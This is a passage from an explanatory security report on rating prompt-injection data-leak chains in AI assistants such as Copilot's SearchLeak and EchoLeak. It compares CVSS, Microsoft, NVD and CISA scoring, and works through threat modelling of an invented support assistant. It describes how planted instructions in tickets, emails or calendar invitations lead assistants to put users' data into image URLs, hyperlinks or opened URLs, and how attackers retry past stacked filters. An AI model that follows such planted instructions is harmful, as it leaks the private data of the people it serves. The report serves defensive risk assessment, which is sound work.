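Neither scorer seems to have accounted for the race between the browser and the sanitiser. In the same comparison, NVD raised the attack complexity of two other Microsoft flaws to High because it identified a race condition. With High attack complexity, SearchLeak would score 5.3. Low is still defensible because the attacker could probably win this race easily, so someone who knew the whole attack could argue for either score.

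### How a 6.5 can be "critical"

Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak lists its severity as Critical and its base score as 6.5. Microsoft assigns the severity label separately, using its own guidelines, so the two can differ. They are easy to confuse, as TechRadar did in *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* when it reported a rating of "10/10 critical".

The label is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's own guidelines. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates prompt injection that lets an attacker take another user's data as Critical if the attack needs no user action, and as Important, one step lower, if the user has to click at least once. SearchLeak needed a click, so the classification points to Important.

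Microsoft may have used a different table. Its advisory classifies SearchLeak as command injection and does not mention prompt injection. Microsoft's classification for online services also considers how sensitive the exposed data is. Microsoft describes the AI table as guidance and says it may depart from it. The advisory doesn't explain the choice.

The severity score made little difference to customers because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers. For a flaw like this, the score mainly affects how quickly the vendor fixes it and whether customers search their logs afterwards.

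### EchoLeak's 9.3

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists two scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. NVD gave EchoLeak and SearchLeak the same value in every field, so its scores do not distinguish a zero-click chain from a one-click chain.

Microsoft's scores for the two chains differ by 2.8 points, and only about one point of that comes from the required click. EchoLeak would have scored 8.6 if it had caused no loss of integrity, 7.5 if its scope had also been unchanged, and 6.5 if it had also required a click.

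The difference in scope is the most doubtful part, because both chains read the user's mail through Copilot and sent the data out through the browser and a Microsoft relay. FIRST's guide supports either value, but it is hard to see why the two chains should get different ones. The image request resembles a flaw in a web application that affects the user's browser, which the guide treats as a change of scope. Copilot reading mail with the user's permissions resembles a database injection where the application and the database share credentials, which the guide usually does not treat as a change of scope.

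Scorers often disagree about scope. NVD's comparison covers 40 Microsoft flaws, each with at least one disputed field. NVD and Microsoft disagreed about scope in 23 of them, though they agreed on 253 of the 320 fields overall, or 79%.

EchoLeak's user interaction rating is also debatable. Strictly, the victim acted by asking Copilot a question, and counting that would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2. The one-click hyperlink version that Aim built first would then get the same score. CVSS 4.0 (2023) handles this better because it distinguishes passive interaction, such as ordinary use, from active interaction. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that it also replaces scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and any "subsequent system" that the attack affects. Both Copilot records use version 3.1.

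### FIRST's rule for chains

FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities. The 2019 CVSS guide adds advice on scoring chains, though this is not a formal part of the system. Under this advice, the analyst should list each vulnerability with its score, then give the chain a score that combines its least restrictive exploitability with its most serious impact.

In FIRST's example, vulnerability A needs an account on the machine but gives the attacker full control, and the formula scores it 7.8. Vulnerability B works over the network once a user acts but does little damage, and it scores 6.3. An attacker can use B to get in and then A to take control. This chain combines B's exploitability with A's impact and scores 8.8.

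Under the rule, all the exploitability values come from one vulnerability. An analyst who instead picked the easiest value for each field would combine B's network access with A's lack of user interaction and get a score of 9.8, even though the attack still needs a user to act.

Leak chains expose a bigger problem with the rule. It assumes that at least one vulnerability does serious harm by itself, and in SearchLeak none did. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis published separate scores, but an analyst might reasonably arrive at these:

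| What the analyst scores | Harm on its own | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot follows instructions in a search query | At most a misleading answer, a low loss of integrity | 4.3 |
| The page renders HTML before the sanitiser runs | None, unless hostile HTML gets into the answer | 0 |
| Bing fetches a picture from a URL | None, because image search is meant to do this | 0 |
| The whole chain | High loss of confidentiality after one click | 6.5 |

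The most serious impact among the three links is a low loss of integrity, so FIRST's rule would give the chain a score of 4.3. The theft happens only when the links work together, so an analyst has to treat the whole path as one vulnerability and score its result. Microsoft apparently did this when it issued one CVE for all three weaknesses.

### What the score leaves out

FIRST's guide warns that a base score measures severity and should not be the only measure of risk. For an AI assistant, the score leaves out much of the risk.

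The first is how much the assistant can read. Confidentiality has only three values, so a chain that leaks one confidential report and a chain that leaks a whole mailbox may both count as High. A chain also has the same base score at a company where Copilot can search everyone's salary files as at one where it can search very little.

The score also reflects little of what the attacker can do with the data. In one of FIRST's examples, a web server gives a stranger the administrator's password. If the analyst does not know whether the attacker can log in with it, the score under the guide is 7.5, based only on the loss of confidentiality. A login code stolen through SearchLeak would be scored the same way, although it may let the attacker into another account within minutes.

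Companies can correct for some of this with CVSS's environmental fields. A law firm that sets its confidentiality requirement to High would raise SearchLeak's score from 6.5 to 8.3. The firm has to calculate this score itself, because NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* offers a calculator but no scores for particular organisations. The adjustment reflects how much the firm values secrecy but doesn't account for how many files its assistant can reach.

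CVSS also has no field for the probability that a model follows an injected instruction, and its Attack Complexity metric can only be Low or High. If a vendor trained a model to refuse nine out of ten hostile emails, the score might not change. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that flaws in probabilistic systems are harder to classify, report and repair. A low success rate for the attack should not lower the score much, though, because attackers can keep trying.

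CVSS also has no way to record whether other chains can send data out through the same relay. Bing relayed data in both SearchLeak and ReLeak, though possibly through different functions. If several chains use one relay, fixing it matters more than any single chain's score reflects.

The base score also doesn't change after a repair. CVSS has optional temporal fields that account for repairs, and they lower Microsoft's SearchLeak score from 6.5 to 5.7. In November 2026, more than a year after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, GCVE's record still listed an automated estimate of a 7% chance of observed exploitation activity within 30 days. Someone might still try the attack, but the estimate is little evidence that it could succeed.

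### Severity schemes for AI

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reports that AIVSS considers an agent's autonomy, tool use, changing identity and unpredictable output. According to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unofficial summary, the system starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds such factors to reach a result between 0 and 10.

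This would help with the first omission, since an assistant that can call many tools would score higher than one that only answers questions. Unpredictability is harder to score. It could justify a higher score because it makes an agent harder to test, or a lower one because it can make an attack fail. AIVSS still scores one vulnerability at a time, so it may not help with shared exits.

AIVSS is unfinished. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the project had planned version 1.0 for the same year. OWASP calls the document a "living framework" that will change as new threats appear. GCVE's record for EchoLeak, updated in November 2026, has no AIVSS score.

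Since August 2023, Microsoft has used an AI classification meant to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing reports (Microsoft, 2023). It is much simpler than AIVSS. Microsoft rates a data leak through prompt injection only by whether the user has to act. An injection that merely changes the model's answer counts as a content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately, and getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope. This makes ratings quick and fairly predictable, but they don't reflect the size of a leak.

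The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) answers a few questions about a vulnerability instead of giving it a numerical score. For EchoLeak, it recorded that an attacker could automate the attack and that the technical impact was total. For SearchLeak, it recorded that the attack could not be automated and that the impact was partial, according to Exploit Intel's page on CVE-2026-42824. SearchLeak requires a click, which is a good reason for the different answers on automation. The difference in technical impact is harder to justify, because both chains could expose whatever Copilot retrieved for the user.

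Intigriti, a company that runs programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security flaws and that harmful or misleading answers are what need different scoring. For leak chains, this argument holds for the type of harm, since data theft is a loss of confidentiality whatever software causes it. It doesn't address how far an attack reaches or how reliably it works.

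### When the vendor says it is not a vulnerability

A leak can also go unscored if the vendor decides it is not a vulnerability. In October 2025 the security company Checkmarx told Microsoft and Google about data leaks through Markdown, and neither treated the report it received as a vulnerability to fix. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* includes both replies.

The report to Microsoft concerned an image in Copilot Chat that could carry a secret out of a developer's environment. Microsoft closed the case on 4 November. It replied that the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, did not work reliably across environments and came with warnings. It also expected developers to review and trust the code they run. Microsoft passed the finding to its engineers but did not commit to a fix.

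Some of these conditions are missing from Microsoft's AI table, which rates a leak as Important even if the user has to click more than once. But Microsoft says in the table's introduction that it considers how easy an attack is, so it could reject a difficult one. Checkmarx concedes that getting the assistant to read the hostile page can be complicated.

FIRST's advice on configurations offers a way to settle such a dispute. The analyst should assume that any reasonable setting an attack needs is in place, but not one that switches off security features or ignores the vendor's documented advice. The dispute therefore depends on whether ordinary developers would take the steps that Microsoft called non-default. Neither side describes those steps in enough detail to tell, and Checkmarx gives no success rate.

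The report to Google was about hyperlinks in Gemini, which can leak data if the user clicks them. Google closed it after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its final reply, Google gave a different reason, that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google's reward programme covers only flaws that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data".

A flaw can be serious and still be impractical to fix, and users do need hyperlinks. Even so, if clicking a hyperlink exposed confidential data, the flaw's CVSS fields could match those Microsoft chose for SearchLeak, which give a score of 6.5. Google might reply that a Gemini user sees the hyperlink and chooses to open it, whereas SearchLeak's victim opened a genuine Microsoft page. But CVSS counts both as user interaction.

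A rejected report is weak evidence that a leak is harmless. Bugcrowd's reviewers closed PromptArmor's report about OpenAI's log viewer, but OpenAI later reopened it. OpenAI also changed its early view that image loading was a feature. Vendors need some threshold for accepting reports, because they receive many reports of attacks that work only in contrived conditions. If they published the threshold with examples, researchers could test their findings against it and challenge refusals more easily.

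### One score per flaw or one per path?

There are good reasons to rate each flaw separately. A flaw in a sanitiser belongs to the team that maintains it, which can reproduce the flaw, fix it and close the ticket. The score also stays the same when someone finds a new way to use the flaw. Separate entries might have made the SearchLeak record more useful, since an entry for Bing's relay would have shown whether Microsoft changed it. Repeatable scoring is a weaker reason than it seems, because NVD and Microsoft often score even single flaws differently.

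The main argument for rating the whole chain is that its flaws may cause harm only in combination. A team that scored SearchLeak's three flaws separately could have given one a low priority and dismissed the other two.

Path scores can also show how much a partial fix helps. With Microsoft's other fields for EchoLeak unchanged, fixing only the Teams relay would have lowered the score from 9.3 to 8.2, because the one-click hyperlink would still have worked.

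But a path score covers only the path someone has found. Once a repair breaks that path, the team closes the ticket, and the remaining flaws may stay in place until an attacker finds a new exit. ReLeak would have been easy to misjudge in this way, since three separate exits relied on the same kind of hostile email. Teams also have to agree on who pays for a repair when the path runs through several of their products.

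Analysts should publish each flaw's score alongside the chain's score, as FIRST advises, and should score the chain by its actual result. The chain's score should decide how urgent the repair is, because it measures what the victim could lose. The separate entries show each team what to fix. A flaw that scores 0 still needs an entry and an owner if the chain depends on it.

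## How can a team assess the risk in its own assistant?

A CVSS score describes a chain that has already been found, but a team that builds an assistant into its own product needs to find possible chains before an attacker does. Unlike outside researchers, the team can see every component and record all the traffic. In the procedure below, it lists every path from text that an outsider can write to a feature that can carry data out, then closes as many paths as possible in code. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar analysis of ChatGPT, in which an attacker needs both a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

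### An invented support assistant

A small software company might add an assistant to the web page where its staff answer support tickets. A staff member opens a ticket and asks for a summary, a look at the customer's account or a draft reply. The assistant reads the ticket, calls an account lookup tool and displays its answer as Markdown. It can also post a summary in the staff chat and export a case file.

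The team starts with the untrusted inputs. Ticket text and attachments are the obvious ones, but customers also fill in some account fields, such as their company's name, and the lookup tool returns those fields to the model. These fields are easy to miss because they come from an internal database, as the planted text in ForcedLeak did.

Next the team lists what the assistant can read. The lookup tool accepts any account number, so one hostile ticket could reach every customer's record. The assistant also sees the whole conversation, which holds a dozen customers' details if a staff member keeps it open all morning.

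The list of exits takes the most work:

| Exit | How data would reach an outsider | What stops it now |
|---|---|---|
| Image from an outside server | The browser requests the image | The CSP |
| Image through an approved resizing service | The service fetches whatever URL it receives | Nothing |
| Hyperlink | A staff member clicks it | Nothing |
| Summary in the staff chat | The chat app fetches a preview | Nothing |
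| Log viewer | A supervisor's browser loads images in stored answers | Nothing, because that page has no CSP |
| Exported case file | A malware scanner visits the URLs in saved documents | Nothing |
| Draft reply | It goes to whoever wrote the ticket | The staff member reads it first |

The reply is easy to overlook as a way for data to leak because sending replies is the purpose of the product. If the attacker wrote the ticket, a reply that contains another customer's address sends that address to the attacker without any URL.

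Developers may not know about all these exits, so the team should also test for them. A tester can put a different URL in each place where an answer ends up, with every URL pointing to a server the tester controls. After a day, the server's log shows which features fetched something. The wait allows for delayed requests, such as the one from a saved file in ReLeak, which came up to eight minutes after the conversation had ended.

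### Drawing the graph

The team can now draw the assistant as a graph, with an arrow wherever text can move from one part to another:

```
ticket text     ─┐                    ┌─> outside image (blocked by the CSP)
attachments     ─┼─> model ─> answer ─┼─> image through the resizing service
account fields  ─┘     │              ├─> hyperlink
                account lookup        ├─> preview in the staff chat
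                                      ├─> log viewer
                                      ├─> exported case file
                                      └─> reply to the customer
```

Three inputs and seven exits give 21 paths. The team then marks the paths blocked by code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), a paper on analysing the source code of AI agents, distinguishes three cases. An outsider's input may directly influence a sensitive operation, the program may have cut the connection between them, or validation code may limit what the input can do. Only the last two count as blocks, and validation counts only if its limits cover the data the team wants to protect.

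In the example, the CSP closes three paths, one for each input, and leaves 18 open. The staff member's check of the draft reply doesn't count as closing a path, because a person can miss things.

A real product may have too many tools for a team to draw the graph by hand. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group at the security company Snyk, published a method called toxic flow analysis that builds the graph automatically. It models the possible sequences of tool calls and labels each tool by how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then scores the dangerous sequences. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the technique promising but "still in its early stages". *AgentLens* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's code and records the guardrails along each path, so that a tester can check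 whether an attack could satisfy or bypass them.

Such tools can find only the arrows in the systems they scan. A scan of the support assistant's tools would probably find the lookup and the export, but it might miss the malware scanner, which belongs to a different system.

### What four filters are worth

Suppose the company leaves the 18 paths open and adds four filters. A classifier reads each ticket, the software marks it as data, a second model reviews the answer, and a third compares the answer with the staff member's question. Each filter misses 10% of hostile tickets. If the failures are independent, 0.1⁴, or one hostile ticket in 10,000, gets past all four.

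The failures are unlikely to be independent, because a ticket that reads like an ordinary request may get past all four filters for the same reason. If 5% of hostile tickets are of this kind, and each filter misses 90% of them but only 5.8% of the rest, each filter still misses 10% overall. The share that gets past all four is 0.05 × 0.9⁴ + 0.95 × 0.058⁴, or about 3.3%, which is more than 300 times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent.

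An attacker who can work on one filter at a time does even better. At a 10% miss rate, it takes about ten wordings on average to get past one filter. If the attacker can tell which filter stopped a ticket and keep the wording that beat the earlier ones, four filters take about 40 tries instead of 10,000. The real number should be between the two, because a change that gets past one filter may trigger another. Participants in LLMail-Inject learned which step had failed, and some teams got past all four defences together.

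The same caution applies to software that scores attack paths. *ATAG* (2025), a method for finding and ranking all the attack paths in an application with several agents, multiplies risk scores from step to step. Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one is the success rate among attacks that got through the earlier steps. Teams usually measure each filter separately on all attacks, which gives them the wrong figures to multiply.

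### What a 2% success rate means

The company's contact form lets anyone file a ticket, so an attacker can try many times. If a planted instruction works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

That figure is lower if the success rate varies between products, because tries against the same product are then correlated. Suppose 2% is an average over many products, and the instruction works 20% of the time in one product in ten and never in the others. An attacker who makes 200 tries against one product then has about a 10% chance of success, which is the chance that the product is vulnerable at all. If the instruction instead always works in 2% of products and never in the rest, 200 tries are no better than one.

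Published tests show the effect of repeated attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), repeated five harmful tasks 25 times each on an agent in AgentDojo. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for Anthropic's later models at different numbers of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models.

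| Model | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Schneier |

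In every row, repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts, but much more often than a single try. A team that knows only the single-try rate can therefore use the formula as an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who keeps making the same kind of attempt.

An attacker who learns between tries can exceed that ceiling. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated settings not used to develop them, so an attacker may not need to know a product in detail.

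Attack success rates don't carry over between products either. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same model often failed with a graphical interface. A team therefore has to test its own assistant.

Even if a team's own test finds no successful attacks, the assistant may still be vulnerable. A clean run of 200 independent tests cannot rule out a true success rate of 1.5%, because at that rate about 5% of such runs would find nothing. An attacker who made 200 attempts at the same rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

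The company should also report each path and each kind of theft separately. CAISI's average success rate of 57% covered both sending a harmless email and emailing out the five largest files in a user's cloud storage, then deleting the originals. Success rates and damage varied widely between the tasks, and CAISI warns that a data-theft task with a low success rate may still deserve attention. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) sets out a risk assessment built on attack paths. It calculates likelihood from the steps along a path and, separately, impact from the attacker's goal.

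### Which links deserve a hard block

A hard block is most valuable where an attacker can retry cheaply, many paths share one arrow, and honest users would lose little. In this product the company cannot block the planted instruction itself, because reading strangers' tickets is the assistant's job. It can add three rules further along:

- **Limit the lookup.** The lookup tool takes the account number from the ticket's own record and ignores any number the model supplies.
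- **Start afresh.** Each ticket opens a new conversation, so the model cannot see earlier customers' details.
- **Remove outside URLs.** Before any screen, log, chat or file receives an answer, code deletes every URL that does not exactly match a page in the company's help centre.

The URL rule closes five exits for each of the three inputs, or 15 of the 18 open paths. The code has to delete the URL rather than display it as plain text, because some chat apps turn a plain address back into a hyperlink. It also has to recognise every URL notation that any of the displays accepts, which the URL filter in EchoLeak failed to do.

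The three remaining paths go through the reply. The other two rules don't close these paths, but they leave little data for the reply to leak. When the assistant handles an attacker's ticket, it can now access only the attacker's account, so the draft reply cannot include another customer's record.

Neither kind of rule would be enough alone. Without the URL rule, an instruction planted in an attachment that an honest customer forwards could put that customer's details into an image URL. Without the limit on lookups, a hostile ticket could request another customer's record, which would go out in the reply unless the staff member caught it.

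Together, the three rules leave no route by which other customers' data can leak. In graph theory, a set of arrows whose removal leaves no route from start to finish is called a cut. Fixing only the resizing service would close three paths and leave 15 open. The company should still fix it, since a CSP without relays protects users if the URL rule turns out to have a gap. It can also keep the four filters, as long as nobody counts them as blocking a path.

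The rules make the assistant less useful, because staff can no longer ask it to compare two customers' accounts and its answers cannot link to outside websites. OpenAI suggests judging whether such limits are reasonable by asking what controls a human in the same job would work under. Its example is a support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so its software caps the refunds.

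### Testing each stage separately

Once the team has drawn the graph, it needs evidence about each arrow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect it. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, tested NVIDIA's own research assistant, which searches documents and the web and then writes a report.

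A tester would normally plant a hostile document and check the final report for any effect, but if there is none, the tester can't tell whether the search missed the document or the model resisted it. Ghosh and colleagues instead inserted the hostile text directly into the search results, then scored its effect on the first summary, the revised summary and the final report.

One evaluation combined each of 22 test threats with 21 attacks and ran every combination five times, which made 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and for most threats another model assigned 0, 0.5 or 1. In a sample of 99 outputs, that model's score exactly matched a human's 76.8% of the time.

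To test for the image leak, one threat used planted text that asked for an image whose URL included the user's email address and a hyperlink whose URL included the user's ID. The report scored 0.5 if it contained the image and link without the user's details, and 1 if the assistant had also filled in the details. Ghosh and colleagues show a report with the details filled in.

The later stages lowered the average risk score for hostile text in search results from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, but the score for attacks typed by the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. Ghosh and colleagues say the two later stages reduced risk by 68% and 65%, but these are probably the shares of risk that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is 0.17.

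The researchers also tried adding a rule against unrelated hyperlinks and text to the final stage's instructions. This roughly halved the risk scores in the threats they retested, but in every one of those threats at least one attack still got the maximum score of 1.0. An average would hide that, so a team should also record the worst result.

These scores are not leak rates. Ghosh and colleagues inserted the hostile text after the search, so the tests don't show how often the search would have found it. The assistant's tools could only search, so the tests don't cover leaks through tools. Ghosh and colleagues also did not measure whether a browser requested the image or check whether the added rule made the reports less useful.

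Skipping the search does have an advantage, because it measures the chance that text passes a stage once it has reached that stage. A team needs this figure for each stage if it wants to multiply the chances along a path. The support company could insert its test text just after the ticket loads, then look for an effect in the model's answer, in the answer after the URL rule, and in the requests that reach its test server. If the text changes the answer but never survives the URL rule, the rule is blocking the leak, and the team knows to preserve it when it next changes the code.

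### Rating the threats to Gemini's users

A team can still rate threats that it cannot test. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a risk assessment standard for cars, and applied it to Google's Gemini assistants. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and rated 14 threats, from spam to opening the victim's windows through smart-home controls.

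Two of the threats leaked data through an exit missing from the support assistant's list. This exit was Gemini's ability to open other apps on Android phones. In one leak, a planted instruction made Gemini put the titles of the user's meetings into a URL, and when the user later thanked Gemini, it opened that URL in the phone's browser. The other leaked the subject of an email in the same way.

Nassi and colleagues rated each threat's impact and likelihood, then looked up the combination in a matrix to get its risk. The impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. By their description, the email theft scores 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge (the attacker needs the victim's email address), 3 for preparation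 time and 2 for user interaction. The average is 2.5, or "very likely", and stolen emails have a "critical" impact, so the risk is critical.

They then rated the threats again on the assumption that five defences were in place, including stricter separation between Gemini's agents and a confirmation before an action that outside data had influenced:

| Risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
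| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

Ten of the 14 threats, or 71%, were rated high or worse at first, although the paper gives the share as 73%. The ratings for the theft of emails and of meeting details both fell to medium.

The ratings after mitigation are estimates, because Nassi and colleagues did not rerun the attacks. They assumed that an attacker would now need a cluster of graphics processors, a doctorate-level expert, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. These assumptions give an average of 7/6, or 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If one powerful computer were enough, the average would be 1.33, and the email theft would be rated high instead of medium. It is doubtful that an attacker would need a cluster, since participants in LLMail-Inject got past four combined defences mostly with emails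 they had written by hand.

Google deployed its own defences, including more confirmations, better detection of suspicious URLs and a classifier. It reports that it reran the original attacks and many variations, but its statement to the researchers includes no success rates. Seven months after that statement, Miggo published its calendar chain against Gemini, which also began with an invitation. The defences may well have stopped the attacks that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated, but a differently worded invitation still worked.

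Averaging the scores is another problem for leak chains, because a chain needs every link to work. Suppose the support company's rules close every path they cover, and an attacker would need an expert, a copy of the source code and a year to find a gap. The attack still needs only a laptop, can happen at any time and relies on an ordinary question. Its six scores would be 3, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. The average is 1.5, which counts as "moderately likely". With a critical impact, the matrix would rate the risk high even though code blocks the path.

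The scale also fits a private person better than a company, because a leak of one customer's email and a leak of every customer's email would both count as critical. The support company could still use the six factors as a checklist for ranking its open paths, but it should mark blocked paths separately and add the number of people affected.

### When to reassess

An assessment describes the product on the day the team made it, and four kinds of change should reopen it.

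An assistant can combine a new tool with every existing one. Invariant Labs points out that an agent may use any combination of its tools, so a team has to consider them all. Three tools allow eight combinations, counting the use of none, and each extra tool doubles the number. If the support company adds a web search, its assistant gains both an untrusted input and a way to send data out, and it can leak data through a request that the URL rule doesn't check.

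Adding a domain to an allowlist can let data leak out even if a reputable company owns the domain. The team should find out whether the service fetches URLs on request and whether anyone can open an account there, as they could on Anthropic's API in Claudy Day. Approved services also change without notice, so the team should repeat the test with its own URLs on a schedule.

A new rendering format, such as diagrams, embedded videos or HTML previews, may load content in a notation that the URL rule doesn't recognise. The team should test the rule against the new format, with the CSP turned off, before releasing it.

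Changing the model can raise or lower every measured rate. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 tries in one benchmark fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Switching to a different version of the same model can raise the rate. In the figures that Schneier quotes, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. If the support company moved from Sol to Luna, it would have to repeat every test that relies on the model's judgement. The code that limits lookups and removes URLs would still work unless Luna wrote hyperlinks in a form that Sol never used.
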